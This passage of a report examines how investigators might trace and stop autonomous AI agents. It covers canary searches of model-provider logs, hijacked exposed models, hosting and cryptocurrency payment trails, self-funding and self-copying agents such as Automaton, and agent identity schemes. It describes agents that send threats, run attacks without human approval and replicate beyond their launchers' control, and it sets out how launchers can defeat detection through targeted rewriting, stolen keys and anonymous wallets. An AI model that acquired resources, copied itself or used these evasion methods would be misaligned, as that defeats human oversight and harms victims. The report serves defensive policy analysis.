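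| Setting | Matches required | Recovery, no resistance | Recovery after general rephrasing | Recovery after targeted rewriting | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches, which affect more than one page in ten, weaken the otherwise strong web result. Requiring all five canaries reduces the false match rate to 2.0% but also lowers recovery to 86.3%.

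The false-match rates come from about 180,000 conversations and 200,000 web pages but only 150 cyber sessions, so one error in the cyber sessions changes their rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues did not test examples of equal length, so some of the recovery in those two settings may be due to the classifier having more text.

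### What resistance costs the agent

General rephrasing barely weakens the search, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting, in which the launcher knows the list and has software change every listed property it finds, is much more effective, reducing recovery in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2%. Conversations are more vulnerable because a short message may show a writing pattern only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text. Against a launcher who knows the list, the method is therefore weakest for agents that write to people, such as Dana's or one that runs romance scams.

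Using more canaries helps somewhat. With nine in a conversation, the recovery rate after targeted rewriting was 92% when two had to match and 47% when four did. But requiring only two matches also returns more unrelated sessions.

Rewriting also damages what the agent reads. In a conversation test with nine canaries, it more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. The share of exercises the hacking agent solved fell from 39% to 17% with six canaries and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, it rose from 21% to 25%, but that comparison rests on only 28 sessions. These figures don't measure the damage that accompanied the drop to 19.2%, because Chocron and colleagues measured damage in conversations with nine canaries rather than five. Losing a few names might hurt a scam agent less than losing a file path hurts a hacking agent.

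The rewriting also needs a model. If the launcher uses a hosted model, the original text, including its canaries, goes into that provider's log instead.

A launcher can also have the agent ignore suspicious input. Since the launcher doesn't know which properties were secretly selected, the agent can be sure of avoiding marked input only by rejecting every input that contains at least *m* properties from the whole list. Ordinary text contains many of these properties by chance. In the cyber test, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors. This table shows how much ordinary input such an agent would have to reject under stricter matching rules.

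| Setting | Matches required | Recovery | False-match rate | Ordinary input the agent must reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 84.0% |
| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 45.9% |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | 42.7% |

A scam agent that ignored 84% of the people who wrote to it would probably earn much less. The recovery rates here apply to someone who deploys an agent without rewriting the input. Targeted rewriting would presumably lower the recovery rate for conversations well below 79%.

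### From a match to an accusation

Suppose a provider had 10,000 sessions in the search window and exactly one belonged to the agent. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 150 unrelated sessions and has a 96.4% chance of also returning the agent's. A session picked at random from the results has less than a 1% chance of being the agent's. The stricter rule, with a false-match rate of 0.2%, returns only about 20 unrelated sessions, but the chance of finding the agent's drops to 79%. A session picked at random from these results still has only about a 4% chance of being the agent's.

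A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions to search. Chocron and colleagues describe millions running at once, and with one million, even the stricter rule would return about 2,000 sessions unrelated to the agent. The authority also has to ask several providers, since it doesn't know which one the agent uses, and if the launcher uses none of them, every match is false.

If the agent keeps responding, the authority could run a second round with a new selection of canaries and keep only the accounts that match both times. If false matches occurred independently, two rounds with a 1.5% false-match rate would leave about two innocent sessions out of 10,000, with a 93% chance of keeping the right one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a conversation that happens to contain many of the listed patterns is more likely to match again.

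A match is therefore a reason to examine a session, but it is far from proof. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log each request for audit, and have their abuse teams or a legal process review matches before anyone acts on them. They also want the threshold to reflect how much harm a false match would do. The reviewer can then compare the session's output with what the victim received. If the model produced the threats to the programmer minutes before they appeared on the site, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. If the session contains nothing similar, the reviewer should discard the match.

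This check can invade the privacy of people who did nothing wrong, because somebody may have to read their conversations to clear them. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained text, and it logs each access in a record they can't alter. A search with 150 false matches intrudes on many more people than one with 20, even if nobody is accused.

Confirming the session does not establish who was responsible. The agent may have followed a malicious instruction on a web page, in which case the account holder launched the agent but an outsider caused the harm. A thief may also have been using the account. Even if neither happened, the name on the account is only as reliable as the checks at sign-up. Investigators still have to show who opened the account and who was using it at the time.

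### Models without an account

Investigators can't trace an agent through a model provider if the person who deployed it runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no outside log. Running a model this way isn't suspicious in itself. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models because they want control over their data.

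People who deploy agents can also use other people's models. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack agent built to do this. That summer, Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators took it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), they instructed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding new targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The request also described about 74 tools the model could use.

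The agent looked for model servers that their owners had left open, company gateways to paid AI accounts, and badly protected test systems. Infosecurity Magazine notes that using other people's models gives the attackers anonymity and avoids the bans a provider would impose. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing. If the attackers use a stolen key to a commercial model, a successful canary search leads to the company that lost the key. If they use an open server, there may be no commercial provider to ask, and the server's owner may not know about the activity.

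Knowing an agent's plan in detail doesn't identify who launched it without a link to a person. Symantec could read the agent's instructions in full, much as a provider could, but they came with no account. A second request, which contained the mining script, arrived a day later from a different address.

The report is better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what they achieved. The decoy did not run the attack tools. It received more than 127,000 requests during the monitoring period, but most came from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers there were or how many victims the agent compromised.

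Exposed models are common, however. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could carry out actions as well as generate text. In March, Zenity Labs observed someone use an exposed server to direct a ready-made hacking agent at a French auction site. On 12 June, Sysdig recorded another attacker using an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. But Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that the company had seen only testing and no attack on a third party.

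Launchers can also buy access that someone else has stolen. Infobae describes an underground market, which Pillar Security identified in January, that resold stolen access to more than 30 model providers at well below the normal price. Shivam (2026) reports that CrowdStrike has found attackers increasingly exploiting companies' AI services and leaving the companies with the bill. Victims can discover the theft from an unexpected bill, but Morin warns that they may not notice an attacker who uses little of their allowance.

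Finding a stolen key is still useful. The provider can disable it, and the company that owns it can investigate how it leaked. The provider may also have the network address the thief's calls came from, which could point to a hosting company with its own customer records. But the account holder is another victim, and an investigator who mistakes that company for the launcher will waste time and may accuse the wrong people.

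### What a ban achieves

Banning an account cuts off the agent that uses it, even if nobody knows who opened the account. Dana's server might keep running, but the code on it would have no model to call.

Providers can also find and ban abusive accounts without a report from a victim. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for prohibited use, with a manual process for projects that repeatedly show suspicious activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of Anthropic's investigations into how attackers use AI. A provider that looks for patterns in its own logs doesn't need a canary, but it can miss an agent whose requests look harmless unless you know what the agent did with the answers.

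A ban stops an agent only while its launcher has no other model to run it on. MJ Rathbun's launcher already used several providers, so a suspension by one might have left the agent running on the others. How soon a banned customer can register again depends on what the provider checks. Symantec's agent had tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers, which could let it replace any model it lost.

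Bans can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Suspending all 20 accounts from the stricter search would cut off about 20 innocent customers, some of whom might run a business on the model. If a thief is using a company's account, disabling the stolen key stops the thief just as a ban would, and lets the company keep working.

The ban is most effective against a launcher who needs the abilities of the best hosted models. Switching to a weaker open-weight model might cause a difficult break-in to fail. But Dana's agent only has to write threatening messages, and a much weaker model can do that.

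## Hosting accounts and payment trails

An agent that loses access to its model may switch to another, but its code still has to run on a computer that somebody pays for. The hosting company keeps an account for each customer, and each payment leaves a separate record at a bank, at an exchange or on a public ledger.

### From a network address to a name

When Dana's agent posts a threat, the code-sharing site records the network address it came from. Public registries list the company that holds each block of addresses, usually with a contact for reporting abuse, so the site can often find the host within minutes. That company may never have dealt with Dana, because large data centres rent machines to smaller firms that rent them out again, and each reseller is another company to ask. If the agent's traffic passes through a relay, the address leads to whoever runs the relay.

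Besides Dana's account and payment details, the host probably has the network addresses from which she managed the server. These can be more useful than the name she gave, which may be false. If she logged in from her flat, her internet provider can match that connection to a postal address.

The host also controls the disk and, unless Dana encrypted it, can read the agent's code, instructions and passwords, and perhaps the keys to its money. People who launch agents usually hold the best evidence of their own intent, but renting a disk leaves a copy of much of it with a company that a court can order to hand it over.

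The programmer can send the host an abuse report with the threats and the times they arrived. This may persuade the host to suspend the server, but hosts don't normally tell strangers who their customers are. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the police can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, connection records and means of payment, but they generally need a search warrant from a judge to obtain the contents of the disk. They can also make the host preserve its records for 90 days while they prepare a subpoena or warrant.

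Getting records from a host in another country takes longer. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign government's request for such records. Since August 2026, authorities in most European Union member states have been able to order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders only reach data the host has collected, which may not include a name.

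Shutting the machine down requires none of this. Hosts reserve the power to do it in their contracts. The *Terms of Service* of Colyseus, a small hosting company, let it suspend or restrict any part of its services at any time and at its own discretion. The *Terms of Service* of BuildOrDie, a platform for bots that try to earn money, allow it to suspend a machine if a payment fails. In principle, a host could stop Dana's agent within hours of reading the programmer's report, without knowing who she is. It should copy the disk first to preserve the evidence.

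The host may not act on a complaint, since Dana is a paying customer and the programmer isn't, and a small firm may have nobody assigned to read complaints. If Dana runs the agent at home, her internet provider can still identify her or disconnect her line, as long as the computer's address is visible.

### Identity checks for rented computing

How much a host's records reveal depends on what it checked when the customer signed up. Many hosts ask only for an email address and a working means of payment. "Know your customer" rules require a business to verify its customers' identities, and banks have been subject to them for decades.

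In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed something similar for cloud computing. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. The stated target was foreign hackers who use American servers. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) explains that providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the government could also have restricted or banned service to particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

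The proposal would have revealed quite a lot about the person who launched a small agent, if that person lived abroad. The 2021 executive order behind it lists the details a provider should record, including names, email addresses, telephone numbers, login IP addresses and the source of payment, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. The order covers any service on which customers can run their own software, which would have included Dana's small server. But if Dana were American, the host would only have had to establish that she wasn't foreign.

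The proposal appears not to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal was also meant to implement parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

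The rules that did take effect concern advanced AI chips. A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the final recipient to screen its remote users to keep out unauthorised parties. A broader rule followed on 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that the centre gives too much computing power to companies based in China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

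The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would exceed the limit. One such server has about 1% of the performance needed to reach it. Dana's small server, which only runs ordinary code and calls somebody else's model, contains no such chips.

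The rule may still spread identity checks beyond its targets. A chip seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the centre can't or won't supply it, the seller must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve the restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A centre can hardly show which customers are Chinese-owned without asking all of them, so people who rent advanced chips abroad may face more questions about who they are.

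The agency's authority to do this is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress for new powers.

| Rule | Status | Whom it checks | What it would reveal about Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Apparently never in force | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Her verified name, if she is foreign |
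| China chip rule, January 2026 | In force | Remote users of certain chips sold to China | Nothing |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Customers of foreign data centres with advanced chips | Nothing |

A hosting provider's identity check records the person who passes it, who may be standing in for someone else. The check makes it harder for an agent to rent a server by itself, because the agent has no identity documents. It is less of an obstacle to a person who releases an agent on purpose, because that person can open the account and give the agent the password. The account records then identify that person, provided they used their own name.

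### Following coins to a person

If Dana paid her host by bank card, the police can take the payment record to her bank, which has checked who she is. Qu and colleagues expect independent agents to prefer cryptocurrency, because banks require a legal identity and a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key. Any person or program can create such a wallet.

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but it keeps the records indefinitely. An investigator can still read them a year later, long after a model provider that keeps logs for 30 days has deleted its own.

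Analysts start by clustering addresses that probably belong to the same owner. Suppose someone has 3 bitcoin at one address and 4 at another, and pays a host 5. The payment has to draw on both addresses, so whoever signed it must have had both keys. The remaining 2 bitcoin, less a fee, usually go to a new address that belongs to the payer. An analyst can cluster the two spending addresses with some confidence and add the new one more tentatively, since it might belong to a second recipient.

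The next step is to match each cluster to a business. In 2013, the computer scientist Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues did this by making 344 transactions with Bitcoin services and noting which addresses the services used. Some of these businesses are exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. If the suspect's cluster has sent money to an exchange that checks identities, investigators can use a court order to get the account holder's name.

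A cluster can wrongly group strangers as a single owner when a service combines their payments into one transaction. Exchanges pool their customers' coins, so an analyst can't follow money through an exchange without its internal records.

The US prosecution of Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan shows that tracing payments can identify people who use accounts in false names, but can take years. In August 2016, Lichtenstein broke into the exchange Bitfinex and moved 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, to his own wallet in more than 2,000 transactions. Over the next five years, about 25,000 of them left that wallet through a long chain of transfers and accounts, some in false names. Investigators followed the money to accounts the couple controlled, then obtained a warrant for Lichtenstein's online storage, where they found a file with the keys to the wallet. In February 2022,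 the authorities arrested the couple and announced the seizure of more than 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth about $3.6 billion. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a court sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months.

Lichtenstein was skilled, knew the police were looking for him and stayed hidden for more than five years. The evidence remained on the ledger throughout, and investigators found the decisive piece in a hosting account. But the stolen money was worth billions, which justified years of work. Investigators wouldn't put that much effort into tracing an agent that costs $720 a month and threatens one programmer, although a single court order might be enough to identify a careless deployer who funded it straight from an exchange account.

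Some cryptocurrencies are designed to prevent this kind of analysis. Monero, the best known, conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount, which leaves analysts much less to group. Their best remaining evidence often comes from the point where someone swaps a private coin for another currency or spends it with a business that keeps records. The owner of a self-held wallet keeps the key instead of leaving it with an exchange. Analysts can still see the wallet's payments if the ledger is public, but they have no company to ask for the owner's name.

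### Freezing the money

Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the ledger, but the issuer of a token held in the wallet may be able to freeze that token. A stablecoin is a digital token tied to a currency, usually the dollar, and its issuer can usually freeze it at a given address. The program that records who owns the tokens rejects transfers from any address the issuer has added to a list of blocked addresses.

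A stablecoin issuer that has a reason to freeze the tokens at an address can do so without knowing the owner's name. In November 2023, Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, froze about $225 million in wallets that it linked to a fraud and human trafficking ring in South-East Asia. The owners still had their keys but couldn't move the tokens.

Freezing the wallet could stop an agent that needs regular payments to keep running, but not immediately. An agent with $50 of prepaid server credit that costs a dollar an hour to run could continue for about two days after the freeze. Someone could keep it running longer by sending money to a new wallet, but that payment would create a new trail.

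The issuer also has to act before the money moves. A transfer can settle in seconds, while a request to an issuer has to go through lawyers. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so an agent's holdings in those currencies can't be frozen this way. If the frozen address belongs to a business that pools its customers' money, the freeze also affects customers who have no connection to the agent.

Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to an independent agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize its funds even when no owner is within reach. They would still hold liable anyone who materially enabled the agent or profited from it, because otherwise people could use the agent to avoid liability.

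### How software pays with x402

Until recently, an agent buying something online usually needed an account that a person had opened. x402, a payment protocol developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, removes that requirement. It is named after status code 402, "payment required", which the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s but few sites used. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* announced a joint foundation with Coinbase to promote the protocol.

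An agent can buy something from a website, such as an article or an hour of computing, without a human approving any step. When the agent requests the item, the site replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment with its wallet key and repeats the request with the payment attached. The site, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain, and the site delivers the item. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the agent can pay a fixed sum, typically in the stablecoin USDC, or authorise a maximum and let the seller charge for what the agent used.

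The seller sees a wallet and a network address but no verified name, so an x402 payment lacks the identity record that a bank card would leave. The payment is recorded publicly, however, and an investigator who knows the agent's wallet can list everyone it has paid. Some of those recipients will be the companies that keep it running. That list can help cut the agent off even if it never leads to the person who launched it. Most of these payments use a stablecoin, so its issuer can usually freeze the money.

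Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that are already able to pay in cryptocurrency.

### Conway's Automaton

Automaton, an open-source agent meant to pay its own costs, is a good test of how much an agent can do without an identifiable company. Its creator, Sigil Wen, released it in February 2026 and aimed to remove the human from every step.

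*Automaton*, Conway Research's description of its software, explains that the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet when it starts and uses it to sign in to Conway's services. The launcher enters a name, a first instruction and a "creator address", which is the launcher's own wallet. The program then runs in a loop of thinking, acting and observing the result. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and at zero it stops. If it does well, it can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy there.

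The launcher doesn't have to register an account under their own name, but other parties still supply nearly everything the agent needs:

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Conway Cloud, on machines that Wen bought | Suspend the server and copy its disk |
| A model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, through Conway | Cut off Conway's access |
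| Spending money | The issuer of its stablecoin | Freeze the wallet |
| New versions of its code | GitHub | Remove the project |

Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to calling these agents "sovereign" because they relied on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought that widening the gap between when an AI acts and when humans can step in was bad for the world.

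His point about dependence holds for the software as released, but that dependence isn't permanent. Kimi K2.5, one of the models on Conway's list, is open-weight, so someone else could host it, and anyone could adapt the agent's public code to run elsewhere. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. If an agent changed suppliers, investigators would have to ask different companies for information, but each company could still cut the agent off.

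The design also leaves unusually good records. Every automaton publishes its wallet address in a public register on Base, a blockchain, and the first payment into that wallet shows where its starting money came from. The disk holds a log of every change the agent has made to its own code, and Conway Research promises the creator full rights to audit those changes. An investigator who obtained the disk from Conway Cloud could read the same log, and probably the creator's wallet address and the first instruction too. These records would not expose a launcher who had supplied an anonymous wallet, but they would give the investigator several leads.

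In the first days, the money mostly came from Wen himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview two days after the launch, reports his claim that thousands of automatons were already running. He was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards. The bank that issued those cards therefore had the name of the person paying for the agents.

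Wen was vague about which ways of making money worked. He said agents with a profitable strategy, for example on prediction markets, had no more reason to advertise it than human traders do. This may be true, but it means nobody can check whether any automaton covered its costs. Conway had announced no outside funding and no company of its own. Six months later, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* still described the project as an experiment and gave no example of an automaton that had covered its costs.

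Other evidence suggests that it was hard for an agent to earn its running costs in early 2026. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of real freelance projects on which one of the best agents of the time completed 2.5% to a professional standard. They also mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts. Running an agent for a week at a dollar an hour costs $168, which would leave about $32 before other expenses. Models have improved a great deal since then and become much cheaper to run, so these figures are weak evidence of what an agent could earn now.

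### Who keeps the earnings

Once an agent makes money and starts copies of itself, the trail back to its launcher depends on where the profits go. Qu and colleagues describe a third arrangement besides the shared and taxed wallets, which both pay the launcher.

If each copy of an agent has its own wallet, as in Automaton, the copy keeps what it earns, and the launcher gives up both the income and the control. If all the copies pay into and spend from a shared wallet, the launcher can empty it to stop them from running or multiplying.

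The taxed arrangement gives each copy a private wallet for its own expenses and a second wallet that it shares with the launcher. When the private balance B rises above a set threshold T, the copy passes on a share r of the surplus:

payment to launcher = r × (B − T).

If each copy sends 25% of its balance above $200, a copy with $280 would send $20. Thirty such copies would make thirty small payments to wallets that the launcher can use. If the launcher then collects the money in one place, anyone can see the payments converge.

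| Arrangement | Trail to the launcher after release | Effect of freezing the launcher's money |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Only the starting money | None on the copies |
| Shared | Continuous | The copies can't spend |
| Taxed | Continuous while copies make a surplus | The launcher loses income, but the copies keep running |

Investigators can follow this money to the launcher, who will eventually want to spend it and may need an exchange to do so. They can also work backwards from the collecting address to find copies they didn't know about. A launcher who shares in the earnings therefore keeps creating evidence for as long as the agents make money.

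Qu and colleagues expect some people who release agents as experiments to choose independent wallets, which would make it difficult to connect the agents to whoever built them. But if each agent funds its copies' wallets directly, the payments on the ledger can be traced back to the original wallet and to whoever first put money in it. The launcher may have made only one of these payments, perhaps years earlier. If that payment came from an exchange that checks identities, it is enough to identify the launcher. Otherwise, the agents' later earnings will not make the launcher any easier to find.

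### Is paying for computing easy to police?

People who worry about agents that spread by themselves disagree about how hard it would be to stop them from renting computers. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* (Segerie, 2024) treats an agent's ability to pay for cloud computing as one of the main variables. If a graphics chip costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for another copy, which can do the same. Segerie thinks the agent would then be very hard to eradicate, because even if every cloud provider wiped its machines, a copy could remain on somebody's own computer and spread again.

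The opposing view is that crime is hard to prevent, but payments for computers are easier to police. A host is a business with an address, staff and a bank account, so a government can regulate it. A group of agents also becomes more visible as it grows. According to one reply to Segerie, such agents would have to live on the fringes of society while people kept trying to shut them down, and once they spent large sums, they would also have to deceive the police and anyone else who might notice. Banks are a partial precedent, since identity checks haven't ended money laundering but have made large transfers harder to hide.

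Another reply to Segerie gives an economic reason for doubt. Companies would run the same kinds of agent legally and under their own control, and competition between them would push the price of AI services down towards the cost of computing. An independent agent would then struggle to earn the surplus it needs to copy itself. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that steals money or computing power, or that a wealthy launcher pays for.

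Those who think policing would be difficult reply that the checks are patchy and that large numbers of the chips are already in private homes, offices and small data centres around the world, with no register of who has them. Some hosts ask customers few questions, and one country with lax rules can undermine strict rules in many others. An agent with money could also pay people to rent or buy machines for it. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud providers and governments would affect how common independent agents are, but not whether they exist.

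Both sides can be right because they are talking about different amounts of computing power. Training a model to compete with the leading laboratories takes so many chips that few sellers could supply them without noticing, but running an agent takes very few. Even an agent using a very large open-weight model, with five terabytes of files, would need only about eight servers with eight H100 chips each to hold the model in memory. Those servers would use about 8% of the limit in the November 2026 rule. An agent that pays for each call to a hosted model needs no such chips.

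Policing payments would do more to keep autonomous agents from growing than to find every one of them. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated renting and add small obstacles to purchases that no human approves. A host could notice one wallet renting forty machines in an hour, but it would have no reason to notice one more small server among thousands.

Someone who deliberately launches an agent can pass an identity check, sign a contract and answer the host's questions, so the purchase looks like any other. Strict checks would do most to stop agents that have no human to do this for them, such as an escaped agent acting alone. When a person is willing to help the agent, the checks are useful mainly for recording who rented the machine.

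## Agent identity schemes

A host may know who rented the machine an agent runs on, but the people the agent deals with can't see the host's records. Under an agent identity scheme, the agent carries a link to a person, and a website can check that link before it lets the agent in.

### From a verified person to a checked credential

Suppose Dana wants a credential for her agent. She first uses a passport and a photo to prove who she is to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office. Her agent has two matching keys, a secret one that signs messages and a public one that lets anyone check the signatures. The issuer signs a short file, the credential, stating that the agent with this public key acts for a person the issuer has verified. The credential also sets limits. It might allow the agent to post on code-sharing sites and spend up to $50 a week until the end of the year.

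When the agent tries to open an account, the site asks for the credential and sends a random number for the agent to sign. A correct signature shows that the agent holds the secret key and hasn't just copied somebody else's credential. The site then checks the issuer's signature, the limits, the expiry date and the issuer's list of revoked credentials. The site doesn't have to learn Dana's name, because some credentials let the holder prove a single fact, such as that they passed an identity check, and keep the rest private.

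If the agent threatens people, the site can report the credential, and the issuer can revoke it. Every site that checks the list of revoked credentials will then block the agent, and the police can ask the issuer for Dana's name. This would close the observability gap. If each new RubyGems account had come with a credential, RubyGems could have asked the issuer on the first day instead of waiting about four months.

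Revoking an agent's credential doesn't stop the agent from running. It keeps its server, model and money unless the companies that supply them check credentials too. A site that checks credentials only at sign-up will also leave the agent's existing account open.

### Binding Agent ID

A signature proves that somebody has the agent's key, but anyone who steals the key can run a different program under the owner's name. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that ties together a person, a program and everything the program does.

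Dana would first pass an identity check at an approved institution, then get a blockchain account that shows a user number instead of her name. Her device would convert an image of her face into a list of 128 numbers and save this template in the agent's configuration file. Finally, she would register the agent under an identifier that combines her user number, a readable name, and hashes of the program and the configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

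To deal with a service, the agent has to supply zero-knowledge proofs. These show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The first proof concerns the person. A camera captures the user's face, and the program checks that the new list of numbers is close enough to the template:

(captured · stored) / (‖captured‖ × ‖stored‖) ≥ τ

The left side is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and τ is the lowest score that counts as a match. A second proof shows that the configuration file still matches the hash on the blockchain, so nobody has replaced the template or the agent's rules.

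After that, the agent produces a proof for every turn, showing that the registered program produced the outputs from the inputs. Each proof also checks the previous one, so nobody can drop, repeat or reorder a step without invalidating the chain. The program also verifies its encrypted connections, which proves that a model's reply came from, for example, OpenAI's server. The service separately checks a credential, signed with Dana's key, that lists the agent's task and permissions, and when they expire.

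Lin and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
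| Third turn | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

A website could easily run the checks. The agent does most of the computation, which would add about an hour over a hundred turns on this hardware. The proof also grows by roughly 250 KB per turn, although Lin and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that its size stays constant.

The link to the person is weaker than the link to the program. The face proof shows that two lists of numbers are similar, but not that the first came from a live camera. Someone who controls the machine could apparently submit the stored template twice. Lin and colleagues guard against forged data from websites but describe no similar protection for the camera. Their design also calls for a fresh face check before sensitive operations, and the agent shuts down or refuses if the check fails. Dana stopped reading her agent's messages, so an agent that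 followed this rule would soon have stopped working.

The program hash covers the code around the model, but most of an agent's behaviour comes from the model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this in other identity designs by registering a valid identity, earning a good reputation with a harmless model and then secretly switching to a malicious one. The paper proposes detecting the switch by comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile. Binding Agent ID can prove which company's server sent a reply, but not necessarily which model produced it, because a customer can usually choose among several models on the same server.

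An agent that rewrites itself, as Conway's Automaton does, would have a different hash after every change, so its owner would have to update the registration each time. The proofs also can't show whether a program is harmful. If Dana registered a program that sends threats, the proofs would show that this exact program sent them, which would be unusually good evidence against her once the institution that checked her identity disclosed her name.

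### Registration plans in China, the United States and Estonia

China has gone furthest with agent identity schemes. On 26 June 2026, it released GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents should identify themselves, find each other and work together. More than 70 companies helped write them. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration service verifies each agent, opens an account for it and issues it credentials and a unique code. The service can suspend or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

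These documents are guidance for now. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that China plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, and warns that every agent operating in China may then need one. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers, but the plan doesn't yet settle how agents will prove their identity or authority to act for someone, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

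In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is mainly about competition. Large platforms would have to let customers use their own agents to shop or manage accounts, and agents would have to act in their users' interests. The June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would also require anyone who offers or operates such an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could use a platform's special interface. This includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so it would cover Dana.

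The duty applies only to platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. The commission could let people register by vouching for themselves (self-attestation), and would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration. A platform may refuse an unregistered agent but doesn't have to. Agents must keep real-time records of what they do for the user, except records the user has told them to delete. This exception protects customers' privacy, but it would also let someone who deployed an agent erase evidence.

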